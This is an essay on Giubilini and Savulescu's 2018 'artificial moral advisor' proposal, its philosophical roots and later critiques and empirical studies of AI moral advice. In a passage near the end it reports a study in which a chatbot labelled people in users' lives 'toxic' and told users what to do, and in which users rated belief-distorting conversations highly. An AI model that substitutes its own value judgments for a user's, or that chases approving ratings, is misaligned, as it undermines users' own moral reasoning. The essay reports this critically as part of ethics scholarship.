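# The influence of Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor on debates about AI and moral enhancement

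## The 2018 proposal and how it became a common reference

An artificial moral advisor is software that gives a person moral advice and leaves the decision to that person. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers then at the University of Oxford, proposed one under that name in a paper published online in December 2017 and in print in 2018. The paper is part of the debate on moral enhancement, which means deliberately intervening to improve people's moral judgment, motivation or conduct. Until then, that debate had mostly been about whether drugs, hormones or genetic selection could make people less aggressive or prejudiced, and whether anyone should use them. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor stays outside the body and bases its advice on the values its user already holds. Later writers on AI and moral enhancement treat it as the standard example of this kind of advisor.

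### What the advisor does

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start with small failures. Someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup but often picks the wrong bin, because they don't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. A shopper who cares about hens has no time to research eggs at the supermarket and goes by the picture on the box. Governments fail in the same way. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which make far more people ill and kill more of them, did not.

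People with good values can still judge or act badly. They may miss relevant facts or misjudge them, as when fear of an outcome makes it seem more likely than it is. They also depart from principles they sincerely hold, as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of committed egalitarians. Some judge well but still act badly because of a weak will or their physical state. Giubilini and Savulescu cite a study that linked low blood glucose to aggression between spouses.

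The advisor deals mainly with the missing facts and the inconsistent judgments. It first needs information about what the user values. A user can enter a criterion, such as animal welfare, but few people think of themselves as utilitarians or Kantians, and many could not state their principles precisely enough for a computer. The software can therefore also ask what the user finds appropriate in various situations, store the answers and work out a set of rules from them. It can also offer a menu of ethical criteria, some of which the user may never have considered. Couples or close friends could share an advisor, which could remind someone booking a restaurant table that their partner is vegetarian.

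The software then gathers the facts that bear on those values. Giubilini and Savulescu modelled this step on a restaurant app, which sorts information about a city by the user's criteria, such as distance, price and food quality, and returns a list of places. They saw no difference in kind when one of the criteria is moral. They cited an existing app from the Humane Eating Project, an American initiative, that finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food, and IBM's Watson, which could read natural language and help doctors with diagnoses. An advisor could also calculate expected utilities, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, where people usually rely on rules of thumb. This calculation would settle the advice for a strict utilitarian but would be one consideration among several for a religious user.

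Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters", basic limits on which values a user may enter and what advice the advisor may give. These would be set when the advisor is programmed, with help from a pool of moral experts. They compare the filters to principles that liberal societies already enforce on everyone, such as tolerance and the protection of life. For example, the advisor would give no advice about killing or stealing. It would therefore be no help in the rare case where stealing might be right, such as to save someone from starvation, which Giubilini and Savulescu accept as long as users know about this limitation. It is disputed whether the filters are enough to stop the advisor from serving bad users well.

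Finally, the advisor gives either one best option or a list of options ranked by how well they fit the user's values. The user may ignore this advice.

Giubilini and Savulescu give no formula for the ranking. In the invented example below, the software scores three restaurants from 0 to 10 on animal welfare, workers' pay and price (a higher price score means a cheaper meal). The first user weights these criteria 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second user, who cares most about pay, weights them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

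| Restaurant | Animal welfare | Workers' pay | Price | Total, first user | Total, second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Restaurant A's total for the first user is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.2. The first user's advisor ranks the restaurants A, C, B and the second user's ranks them B, C, A, although both use the same facts. New facts can also change the order. If the software receives evidence that A buys its meat from a worse farm than it advertises, and lowers A's welfare score from 9 to 6, A's total for the first user falls to 5.4 and C moves to the top.

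A weighted sum suits only people who are willing to trade one value against another. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat in a place that serves meat, however well it pays its staff, needs a rule that excludes such restaurants before any scoring starts. Giubilini and Savulescu clearly want to serve both kinds of user, since they mention deontological users (people who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences) alongside utilitarian ones, but they don't specify how the system would do this.

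Giubilini and Savulescu also imagine versions of the advisor that experts set up for users. A Catholic moral expert could enter criteria that fit Catholic doctrine, and a utilitarian philosopher could do the same for utilitarianism. This would help someone who wants to be a good Catholic but does not know which principle applies to the case at hand. All versions would have to respect the same basic filters. The arrangement is meant to allow for value pluralism, the fact that reasonable people hold different moral values. However, it shifts some authority from the user to the expert, who decides what the user's chosen moral outlook requires.

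Some advice will seem wrong to the user, as when the advisor tells a utilitarian to give half their income to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu count such disagreement as a benefit because it pushes the user towards reflective equilibrium, the coherence a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgments to fit each other. The user might decide that large donations are a duty, or settle on giving a third. Adjustments like these, made within one moral outlook, lead to narrow reflective equilibrium. If the advice makes the user doubt utilitarianism itself and weigh it against rival outlooks, the result is wide reflective equilibrium.

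The advisor is less helpful against weakness of will. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest supplementing it with sensors that alert users to a bodily state likely to make them aggressive, so that they can put off a difficult conversation, or with neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They admit that neurofeedback research was at an early stage.

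Savulescu was already known for arguing, with Ingmar Persson, that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement by biomedical means. In the 2018 paper, he and Giubilini claim that the advisor escapes the usual conservative objections to drugs, though not that it is better than drugs. They reason that people can start or stop using it like any other computer program, and that nobody has to alter human nature. Critics of bioenhancement who also reject the advisor would therefore need new reasons.

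### Firth's observer and the conditional form of the advice

The paper's subtitle pairs the "ideal observer" with artificial intelligence. The ideal observer comes from the American philosopher Roderick Firth, whose 1952 article Jason Kawall describes as perhaps the best-known explicit defence of this type of theory. Firth argued that calling an act right means that an imagined judge would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. The judge knows all non-moral facts, can picture and use all of them at once, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. One early critic objected that nobody fits this description. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that software might come closer to it than people do.

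The advisor gives up the first two traits, complete knowledge and the ability to use it all at once. Firth could not restrict his observer to the morally relevant facts, because a test of moral relevance would assume the definition of morality he was trying to give. A working program, however, cannot process every fact, so it needs a way to select the ones that matter, and this design uses the user's values. If the user cares about hens, for example, the advisor looks up information about farms.

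The advice is therefore conditional on the user's principles. Firth called his observer "absolute", by which he meant that its moral statements contain no open or hidden reference to a particular speaker, as in "I like" or "some people think". The advisor's statements do contain such a reference, because "you ought to do x" is short for "if *these* are your principles", then you ought to do x. Two users can therefore receive opposite advice about the same restaurants without any contradiction. Giubilini and Savulescu want this result because they think an advisor should respect its users' autonomy as moral judges. They cite the philosopher Richard Brandt, who held in 1955 that a relativist version of Firth's theory would keep most of its other features. They call their own version *quasi*-relativist because the advice depends on the user's principles, but only within the limits that the filters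 set.

The remaining traits apply to the advisor with qualifications. It is disinterested in that it favours no person or thing unless the user instructs it to, as a selfish user may. It is dispassionate because it has no emotions to distort its calculations, but it may recommend emotions to its user, such as compassion for someone in pain or anger at an injustice. The advisor does not meet the requirement of being a normal human in other respects, but Giubilini and Savulescu answer that the user does, and that user and advisor together can therefore count as normal.

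Consistency means that the same values, applied to the same facts and the same kind of request, yield the same advice. It must have seemed the easiest promise to keep, since conventional software behaves this way without special effort. But Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, point out that a language model given the same dilemma twice can produce different judgments with different reasons behind them.

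### From proposal to standard example

Giubilini and Savulescu submitted the paper in August 2015, and *Philosophy & Technology* accepted it in March 2016, about twenty months before it appeared online. Their footnotes show that they consulted the web pages for Watson and the restaurant app in July 2014. They were writing before large language models existed, and their design is dated in assuming that programmers would enter values and filters as explicit criteria.

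Savulescu and Maslen (2015) had already proposed a similar AI in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*. It would monitor the physical and environmental conditions that affect moral decisions, alert people to their biases and advise them on what to do. In response to the objection that moral enhancement must fail because nobody can agree on a single account of right action, Savulescu and Maslen argued that an "agent-tailored" AI would preserve the plurality of values and strengthen the user's autonomy. Giubilini and Savulescu cite this chapter when they introduce their own software, and add the name "artificial moral advisor" and the detailed comparison with Firth. Before their paper came out, Klincewicz (2016) had already objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* that the 2015 proposal was not robust enough to guide users' behaviour. Klincewicz preferred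 a system that would try to persuade users with arguments from theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism.

Later classifications of proposals did much to establish the paper's place in the literature. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers distinguished exhaustive enhancement, in which a system makes moral decisions and people carry them out, from auxiliary enhancement, in which a system helps people decide by their own values. Their examples of existing auxiliary proposals were the 2015 chapter and the 2018 paper. They thought such an advisor leaves its user too passive, and argued instead for a Socratic assistant, which questions the user's reasoning and does not recommend actions from a stored set of values.

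Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, reclassifies the proposals into three classes. "Substitutive" systems correspond to the exhaustive type. The auxiliary type splits into "value-driven" systems, which apply the values a user has chosen, and "value-open" systems such as the Socratic assistant, which help the user examine values without fixing any beforehand. The value-driven class contains only two proposals, again Savulescu and Maslen's and Giubilini and Savulescu's. Berber also uses the 2018 paper's diagnosis of human failings to explain why anyone would want moral enhancement, and quotes its examples of the cup and the eggs to show what the advice would look like. In Berber's view, all proposals for AI moral enhancement, including this one, remain speculative because nobody has yet built a tool specifically for the purpose.

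The advisor as usually cited is somewhat simpler than the original. Berber presents the 2018 advisor as a choice among preset versions, although Giubilini and Savulescu also describe users who enter their own criteria or let the software infer them from answers. Berber also calls value-driven systems value-neutral and says that their designers do not intend them to change users' values. That is hard to reconcile with the filters, or with Giubilini and Savulescu's hope that the advisor might one day act as a "persuader". Readers who know the proposal only from later classifications will think it more passive than it was.

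Other authors assign credit differently. Poszler and Lange (2024), in *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, reviewed 45 publications and separated "process-oriented" systems, which guide a person's own deliberation, from "outcome-oriented" ones, which point to a particular decision. They cite the 2018 paper for the observation that people can now outsource decisions with an ethical side, but cite Savulescu and Maslen when they mention "artificial moral advisors" as a type of system. By then the term was becoming less tied to any one design. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, use it for any machine that offers moral advice, and ask under what conditions people can learn morality from such machines.

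Kim and Ahn, who have built an advisor from several language models, call the quasi-relativist ideal observer the "foundational model" of the artificial moral advisor. They think it redirected a field that had concentrated on artificial moral agents, which are systems that act on their own moral judgment. The two terms are easy to confuse because both are abbreviated as AMA.

Researchers who test language models have also taken up the term. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, examines 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of these models. It gives two reasons why the subject is urgent, one of which is that artificial moral advisors are "already being deployed" to help people who face dilemmas, often under time pressure. The survey cites the 2018 paper for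 this claim. That paper discusses time pressure and mentions existing software such as Watson and the restaurant app, but it only proposes the advisor, so it cannot support a claim about deployment. The citation works better as a source for the term.

The survey's findings still bear on the 2018 design. That advisor has to identify which facts matter to its user, but Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all the tests use short scenarios in which someone has already selected those facts. Only 3 of the 69 papers tested whether a model can recognize that it needs more information. Just 13 tested what they call steerability, the ability to adjust a model's moral outlook during use, for instance through instructions in the prompt. In 52 papers, the researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, which makes little sense for an advisor whose correct answer depends on who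 is asking.

Snoswell and colleagues recommend more work on steerability within reasonable bounds. This sounds much like Giubilini and Savulescu's idea of user values within moral filters, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because Snoswell and colleagues draw on the political philosopher John Rawls for the idea of the reasonable and cite recent research on AI alignment for steering. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems follow intended values or goals. Developers of personalised language models have the same aim, and adapt a model to one person using that person's writings, choices or feedback.

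Citation counts are a poor measure of this history because each citing paper adds one to the total, however it uses the proposal. Berber builds a class around the proposal, while Snoswell and colleagues cite it once for a claim it does not support. Poszler and Lange also cite it, but they credit the advisor itself to the earlier chapter.

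## Should a moral advisor give answers or ask questions?

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor gives answers. Lara and Deckers thought people would gain more from a system that asks questions, and several later writers have agreed. Much of the dispute depends on how people react when the advice surprises them.

### The argument from surprising advice

The first objection Giubilini and Savulescu raise to their own proposal is that people may refuse to act on the advice when it conflicts with their intuitions. Software that makes up for the weaknesses of human intuition will sometimes recommend things that intuition rejects. They reply that this conflict pushes users towards reflective equilibrium. For example, the advisor tells a utilitarian to give away half their income, but intuition counts such a gift as supererogatory, meaning good but more than duty requires.

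This user can accept the duty, settle on a third, or weaken the principle itself. Savulescu had earlier defended a duty of "easy rescue", and a utilitarianism built on it would require people to maximise utility only when the personal sacrifice is not too great. Other users may add religious or deontological elements to their utilitarianism, or give it up. The software can store the new criteria so that its later advice better matches the user's current beliefs.

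Giubilini and Savulescu think most people cannot weigh rival moral principles against each other without outside help. They base this on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that liberals and conservatives rely on different moral intuitions, which reasoning does little to change. They also think an external advisor is easier to assess than one's own dispositions, though they admit that users will judge its advice by the same values that produced it.

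The argument works only if the advice differs from what the user already thought and the user neither obeys it at once nor dismisses it. The user must also see which principle led to the advice, or they will not know what to revise. Giubilini and Savulescu want the advisor to show users the full consequences of their actions, but they do not require it to explain how it got from the user's values to its recommendation.

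### Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant

In 2020, Lara and Deckers made two objections to both the 2018 paper and Savulescu and Maslen's earlier proposal. The first is that the user remains too passive. After choosing their values, users only have to accept or reject the machine's advice. They do not need to understand how it follows from those values, so they learn little, and if the machine stopped working they might make no better decisions than before they used it.

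The other objection is that a system built on fixed values does not encourage users to question them. Users could change their settings at any time, but Lara and Deckers doubt that many would. People dislike revising their values, and may dislike it even more when a reliable machine seems to support their decisions. Savulescu and Maslen had conceded that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

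With the Socratic assistant, the user proposes a solution to a moral problem, the assistant examines it, and the user makes the final decision. Lara and Deckers give the assistant six functions. The table illustrates them with an invented user who thinks people should do as much good as they can and plans to give a tenth of their income to charity.

| Function | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
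| Checking facts | Ask what evidence the user has that the charity achieves much, and point out figures that contradict it |
| Clarifying concepts | Ask what the user means by money they "need" |
| Testing logic | Point out that a duty to do as much good as possible does not obviously stop at a tenth |
| Testing ethical plausibility | Describe how the main ethical theories treat large donations, and mention that common opinion does not require them |
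| Warning of personal limitations | Mention that the user has slept badly and might decide better tomorrow |
| Advising on execution | Find a practical way to make the donation after the user has settled on an amount |

Lara and Deckers took the idea partly from older teaching software. One program presented the case of Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who demanded that his doctors stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and periodically asked students whether the doctors should comply. After each answer it offered information that might change the student's mind.

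The two designs overlap. The 2018 advisor may question users to find out their values, and the Socratic assistant gives practical advice once the user has reached a decision. The assistant is also less free of moral commitments than Lara and Deckers intend. If a user justifies one act by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons whatever the consequences, the assistant is supposed to ask for a higher criterion that reconciles them. W. D. Ross recognised several basic duties and no master principle above them, so a follower of his would see no fault in the user's reasoning.

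Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, named the assistant SocrAI and based the objections on a theory of autonomy. On this theory, people are autonomous when they have examined the values behind their actions, identify with them and have the resolve to act on them. The 2018 advisor does better by this standard than machines that decide for people or subtly steer them, because its users supply the values and can refuse the advice. But they can do both without reflecting, so Lara denies that the advisor significantly increases their autonomy or truly enhances them morally.

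SocrAI would be neutral about substantive values and hold users only to procedural standards, such as consistency, clear concepts and respect for evidence. Lara takes these standards partly from an article by Schaefer and Savulescu, so Savulescu, who co-invented the 2018 advisor, also helped supply the standards for its main rival. Lara also adds a function, cognitive empathy, the ability to work out how other people think and feel without necessarily wanting to help them. Virtual reality would let users experience a situation from the position of someone their decision affects.

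Lara then asks why a human teacher could not do all this, and answers that the software could process more information, be available at any hour and, if well designed, have no emotional biases. It should not look like a person or an animal, so that users do not become attached to it. In 2021 Lara still thought human teachers were much more agile in conversation, but language models have since largely removed that advantage. Many people also dislike having their beliefs questioned, and better technology will not solve that problem. Lara accepts that only those who to some extent share Socrates's view that the unexamined life is not worth living will want to take part, so the people who examine their values least are the least likely to use the assistant.

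### Whether the objections hold

The objection about fixed values does not fit the 2018 paper well. Lara and Deckers describe the advisor as a set of versions from which the user picks one, a simplification that Berber later made too. They connect reflective equilibrium with that choice, saying that a Catholic version keeps the user's views in line with Catholic teaching and that users can balance the Catholic outlook against others. Their summary leaves out the argument from surprising advice and the other ways Giubilini and Savulescu hoped to make users think. The advisor might suggest values they had not considered, report what admired moral figures chose in similar situations, or prompt reflection and empathy with stories and games.

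Still, the 2018 paper only briefly suggests that the software could do these things, while the Socratic assistant would do little else. Lara and Deckers may also be right that users will ignore such prompts. That is a prediction about behaviour, so the paper's text cannot refute it.

The objection about passivity is stronger. Giubilini and Savulescu claim that the advisor could help with "education, growth and moral development", but nothing in its basic routine makes users practise moral reasoning. How much this matters depends on what the advisor is for. The shopper who cares about hens already has the value but lacks the time and the facts. Questions about the meaning of animal welfare would not help the shopper choose eggs. Lara and Deckers judge the advisor by how well people decide without it. Reading glasses are useful even though they don't improve eyesight once removed, so anyone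 applying this test needs to explain why moral judgment is different.

### Moral skill, deference and inspiration

Landes and colleagues take up the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about moral deskilling, the loss of moral abilities through lack of practice. People who always navigate by GPS lose some of their sense of direction, which may be acceptable given the convenience. But Landes and colleagues argue that moral skills are valuable in themselves, and that no gain in other skills makes up for losing them. They also count something as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motivation. A user who does the right thing only because the machine recommended it is no better motivated than before.

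The main distinction Landes and colleagues draw is between deference and inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks, he has inspired her to find out for herself. Sonja learns the same thing either way, but Landes and colleagues think the difference is important in moral matters, because someone who knows only on authority that stealing from a friend is wrong will struggle with a slightly different case. They also argue that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, and that virtue takes practice.

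Landes and colleagues want "inspiration machines", which help users make up their own minds, rather than "authority machines", which issue directives. The difference depends on whether users treat the output as something to think about, not on whether it is phrased as a question or a statement. Asking a diner whether they are *sure* they want the steak can be a way of telling them not to eat it. A flat statement that eating steak is right because it brings the most pleasure can make the diner wonder whether pleasure is a good enough reason. Users will think about the output only if they expect it to be worth the effort, so the machine needs some credibility without becoming an authority.

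Landes and colleagues think the 2018 design works only for people who already have the right values, and that it encourages laziness, because users may feel that their moral work is done once they have set it up. They think users who disagree with the advice can only defer to it or reject it. They also argue that surprising advice gives users no reason to reflect if they treat the machine as an authority. This is true, but it assumes that users would treat it that way, which is the point in dispute. Giubilini and Savulescu expect users to argue with the advice, which would make it inspiration by Landes and colleagues' own definition. Part of the criticism also applies only to an advisor that gives no reasons for its recommendations, which a designer could easily change.

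Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, share the worry about lost skills and add that people with weakened judgment could no longer tell when the machine was wrong. They also warn of moral disengagement, in which people excuse questionable behaviour, as when a chief executive treats a moral decision as purely economic. People could use the advisor's recommendation as another such excuse.

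They also think speed and consistency, two advantages that Giubilini and Savulescu claim for software, are not always good. One of their examples is Rosa Parks, who broke the law in Alabama in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. This example is a weak objection to the 2018 advisor, which is consistent in that it gives the same advice for the same values and facts. Its advice need not follow the law, and it could have advised a user with Parks's principles to stay seated, provided the moral filters allowed it.

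Volkman and Gabriels are not satisfied with the Socratic assistant either, because the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose several AI mentors, each trained in one moral tradition, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, that would debate with the user and each other. They would measure success as philosophy teachers do, by how clearly, cogently and sensitively the user takes part in the discussion. They accept that this could make moral improvement harder.

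The mentors resemble the Catholic and utilitarian versions of the 2018 advisor, except that the user would hear from many of them and none would give a ruling. Volkman and Gabriels cite the 2018 paper but do not draw this comparison. They name other proposals as possible modules, including Klincewicz's Stoic system.

The term "artificial moral advisor" now also covers systems that ask questions. Giubilini and Savulescu introduced it for software that gives answers, and Lara and Deckers proposed the questioning design as an alternative. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* nonetheless describes such advisors as systems that support moral development through "a Socratic process".

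### How people respond to moral advice from AI

Whether users would argue with an advisor or obey it is an empirical question. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested how strongly advice affects people's judgments and whether giving reasons makes a difference. In May 2023 they asked people online whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five others. Before answering, participants read advice that ChatGPT had produced in December 2022. The advice was either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unspecified "moral advisor". The analysis covers the 1,269 participants who could afterwards correctly identify both their advisor and the advice.

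| Source of the advice | With an argument? | Said pushing is right after advice in favour | Said pushing is right after advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Including an argument made no statistically significant difference, although people found advice with an argument more plausible. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a dilemma and justify their choice to themselves afterwards. The study had no group without advice, so the figures measure the gap between people given opposite advice, not how far either kind of advice moved people from their own opinion.

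Earlier research had found that most people think it wrong to push the stranger, so the advice to push is a good example of surprising advice. The result partly supports Giubilini and Savulescu, because people evidently do not dismiss such advice. But their argument depends on people reflecting on the advice. If participants had weighed the reasons, the presence of an argument should have made a difference, and it did not, which supports Lara and Deckers. The experiment also suggests that people may defer as much to an advisor that explains itself as to one that does not.

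The result is also awkward for Lara, who relies on good arguments to persuade people. Lara would reply that people are more motivated by arguments they have worked out for themselves, and that participants who read a short transcript had no chance to do this. The experiment also did not test advice derived from the participants' own principles, which is the kind the 2018 advisor would give.

People may follow such advice without being keen to seek it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 participants rated their willingness to consider asking a highly trained chatbot for moral advice. The average rating was 2.38, below the scale's midpoint of 3 ("somewhat"). This weakens the fear that people will rush to hand over their moral decisions, but the ratings were self-reported and collected when far fewer people used chatbots.

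Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, directly compared styles of assistance. They instructed five language models to adopt each of four personas: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar" meant to combine questioning, empathy and analysis. Each model discussed six dilemmas in each persona, such as whether to report fraud at work, in three-turn conversations. Coders scored the resulting 360 replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities. To reward balance, the final score in effect subtracts the standard deviation of a persona's six scores from their average.

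The Socratic persona had the highest average, 5.95, but came third with a final score of 4.60 because its performance was uneven. It was good at supporting autonomy and structured thinking but weak at responding to emotion. The virtue exemplar averaged only 5.64 but was much more even, and it had the highest final score, 5.36. The rational counsellor came last on both measures.

Wu and colleagues' results offer modest support for mixing questions with advice, but they are not evidence that questions improve anyone's moral judgment, since no users took part and one researcher scored about 80% of the material alone. The qualities scored also included guiding questions and value neutrality, which favours a Socratic style from the start. Wu and colleagues cite neither the 2018 paper nor Lara's work, and take their idea of moral midwifery from scholarship on Socrates and from educational psychology.

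Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour outside experiments in *Who's in Charge?*, using language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One of their categories covers users who delegate moral judgments to the AI. In moderate cases, users do this regularly and the AI becomes the "arbiter of right/wrong". In severe cases, they do it systematically, for instance by saying that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 severe cases daily.

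The low rate counts against the prediction that people will generally give up their moral judgment to machines. However, around 40% of the conversations were about software development, where moral questions seldom arise. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had demonstrably adopted a value judgment that conflicted with their own values, but transcripts would rarely show such cases.

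The content of the conversations supports the critics more. In some, the AI called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they valued. The Socratic assistant is meant to avoid this. But Sharma and colleagues are concerned about the AI's values replacing the user's, and Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is also meant to prevent that, by working from values the user has supplied.

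Sharma and colleagues also found that users who rated their conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Developers commonly use such ratings to train their models, which gives them a commercial reason to build assistants that give answers, even if people would learn more from assistants that ask questions.

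## The user's own values or correct values?

A moral advisor has to judge its user's plans by some set of values, whether it gives answers or asks questions. Giubilini and Savulescu let the user supply those values, and they themselves raise the objection that the advisor would work equally well for a saint and a psychopath.

### The saint, the psychopath and the filters

The software applies whatever criteria it receives, so it would serve selfish or cruel aims as efficiently as generous ones. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that even surprising advice improves only people who already have a basic commitment to being moral, and that many people lack this commitment.

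Giubilini and Savulescu reply with the moral filters, which they try to defend without settling whether morality is relative. They point out that a relativist can still think some moral codes better than others, citing Gilbert Harman and David Wong, two philosophers who defend forms of relativism. They rely more on a practical comparison with liberal societies, which enforce some principles on everyone because people with different outlooks have to live together.

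But a law against killing leaves citizens free to ask whether killing is ever right, whereas a filter stops the advisor from helping them answer that question. Giubilini and Savulescu expect justified killing to be rare, and hope that later versions of the advisor could distinguish killing someone who is about to blow up a building from committing a terrorist attack. However, doctors and families regularly decide whether to withdraw treatment from dying patients, and whoever writes a ban on advice about killing people has to decide whether this counts as killing. They also have to decide whether a fetus is a person, a question on which liberal societies are divided.

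The filters also leave part of the objection unanswered. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner, or to do as little for an ageing parent as the law allows, breaks no rule against killing or stealing. Programmers could add a broader filter, such as "reciprocal respect", which Giubilini and Savulescu list among the principles that societies already enforce. But broader filters would make the advice depend less on the user's own values.

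It is also unclear why moral experts should set these limits. Giubilini and Savulescu explain moral expertise with a passage by the philosopher Peter Singer about someone who wonders whether to eat meat. Singer suggests that this person would do better to learn how farmers raise animals and how much animals can suffer, then combine these facts with "whatever moral views" the person holds. Singer is describing skill in applying values, which does not entitle anyone to decide which values other people may enter. In liberal societies, legislators make such decisions and voters can replace them. Giubilini and Savulescu propose no similar check on the experts.

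Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, add that any choice of filters favours some moral principles over others, although people don't agree on which principles deserve it. They also doubt that any principle holds without exception. For example, a filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses, and a filter against all violence could block advice to tackle an armed attacker.

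### A first step away from relativism

Although the advisor they proposed in 2018 starts from the user's own values, Giubilini and Savulescu write that relativism is "not a defensible position". They call the advisor "a practical first step towards non-relativism" because it could also suggest other values. More advanced versions would aim for "at least a rational intersubjectivity", which presumably means agreement among people who reason well. The advisor might even help users develop "more objectivist moral codes", and ideally it would be an adviser and "perhaps even persuader".

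Someone can believe, without contradiction, that some moral answers are correct and that software should still start from the user's values, either because nobody can be sure which answers are correct or because people are more easily persuaded by arguments that start from what they already believe.

Persuasion is harder to reconcile with the claim that the advisor would respect and even enhance autonomy. Giubilini and Savulescu say it would do so because it lets people "implement their own moral perspective in the best possible way", but a persuader tries to change that perspective.

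The software can apply users' own values and also argue for more objective ones if it persuades only by giving reasons that users can examine and reject, as a friend might. But Giubilini and Savulescu also mention personal stories, games and engagement with the user's psychology. An advisor connected to their proposed sensors would know its user's values, moods and blood sugar, and a user who thought it was only applying their principles would not be on guard against persuasion. Requiring the software to tell users when it is arguing for values other than their own would remove much of the conflict, but the paper does not require this or explain who would decide which values count as more objective.

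Richter (2026) argues in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that work on moral advisors needs a metaethical framework for moral expertise, meaning an account of what moral knowledge is and who could have it. Richter adds that it is still unclear how such systems could work without influencing people subconsciously. Developers can test "epistemic" advisors, such as systems that detect cancer, and reduce their risks. Chatbots are harder to test because the same system can act as a partner, a therapist or an advisor. Moral advice also has no equivalent of the biopsy that can confirm a cancer diagnosis.

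### Improvement by a person's own standards

If an advisor measures improvement by the user's own values, nobody else needs authority over those values. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) take this approach in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, considering only people who want to become morally better, judged by their own values. Their example is Flora, who has to order lunch after listening to her friends argue about climate change and animal welfare. She might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian but order the roast beef anyway. She might wrongly believe that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or she might start to think that she has always given animals too little weight compared with people.

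People with almost any moral outlook could recognise failings like these in themselves. Flora's doubts about animals also show that people's values can change even when they are judged by those values, since she can come to see one of hers as a mistake. O'Neill and colleagues concentrate on errors like the one about the salmon, where the user's values are clear but are misapplied.

They cite the 2018 paper for several design ideas, such as ways to find out what a user values. They also discuss three ethical problems that remain even if everyone accepts the user's standard. The software needs sensitive data about people's moral views, it cannot be free of outside influences, and it may lead users to adopt beliefs or make decisions without adequate reasons. The outside influences make it less clear that the values are the user's own. For instance, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor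 could learn from the choices of other people with similar values, in which case some of what it presented as Flora's outlook would come from those people.

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) would let software correct people's moral judgments more extensively, though still by their own standards. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. The software would predict what he would have decided without these handicaps.

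To model people's judgments about who should get a kidney, researchers first ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and should not affect the decision. In early surveys, almost everyone thought that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependents. Researchers then show participants pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as one with more dependents and one with a longer life expectancy. Participants choose a patient or flip a coin, and researchers use machine learning to model each person's judgments from these responses.

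Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to correct these models for three kinds of error:

| Source of error | How researchers would detect or reduce it |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Give participants different amounts of information and see whether their judgments change |
| Confusion | Vary how many features they see, for example three, six or nine, and check whether the weight they give each one changes |
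| Bias | Leave out features that participants themselves consider irrelevant, and check whether others, such as postcodes, bring them back indirectly |

If the corrected model's answer differed from the surgeon's at 3 a.m., he would have a reason to think again or ask a colleague. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the model's answer as evidence of what is right and leave the decision to him.

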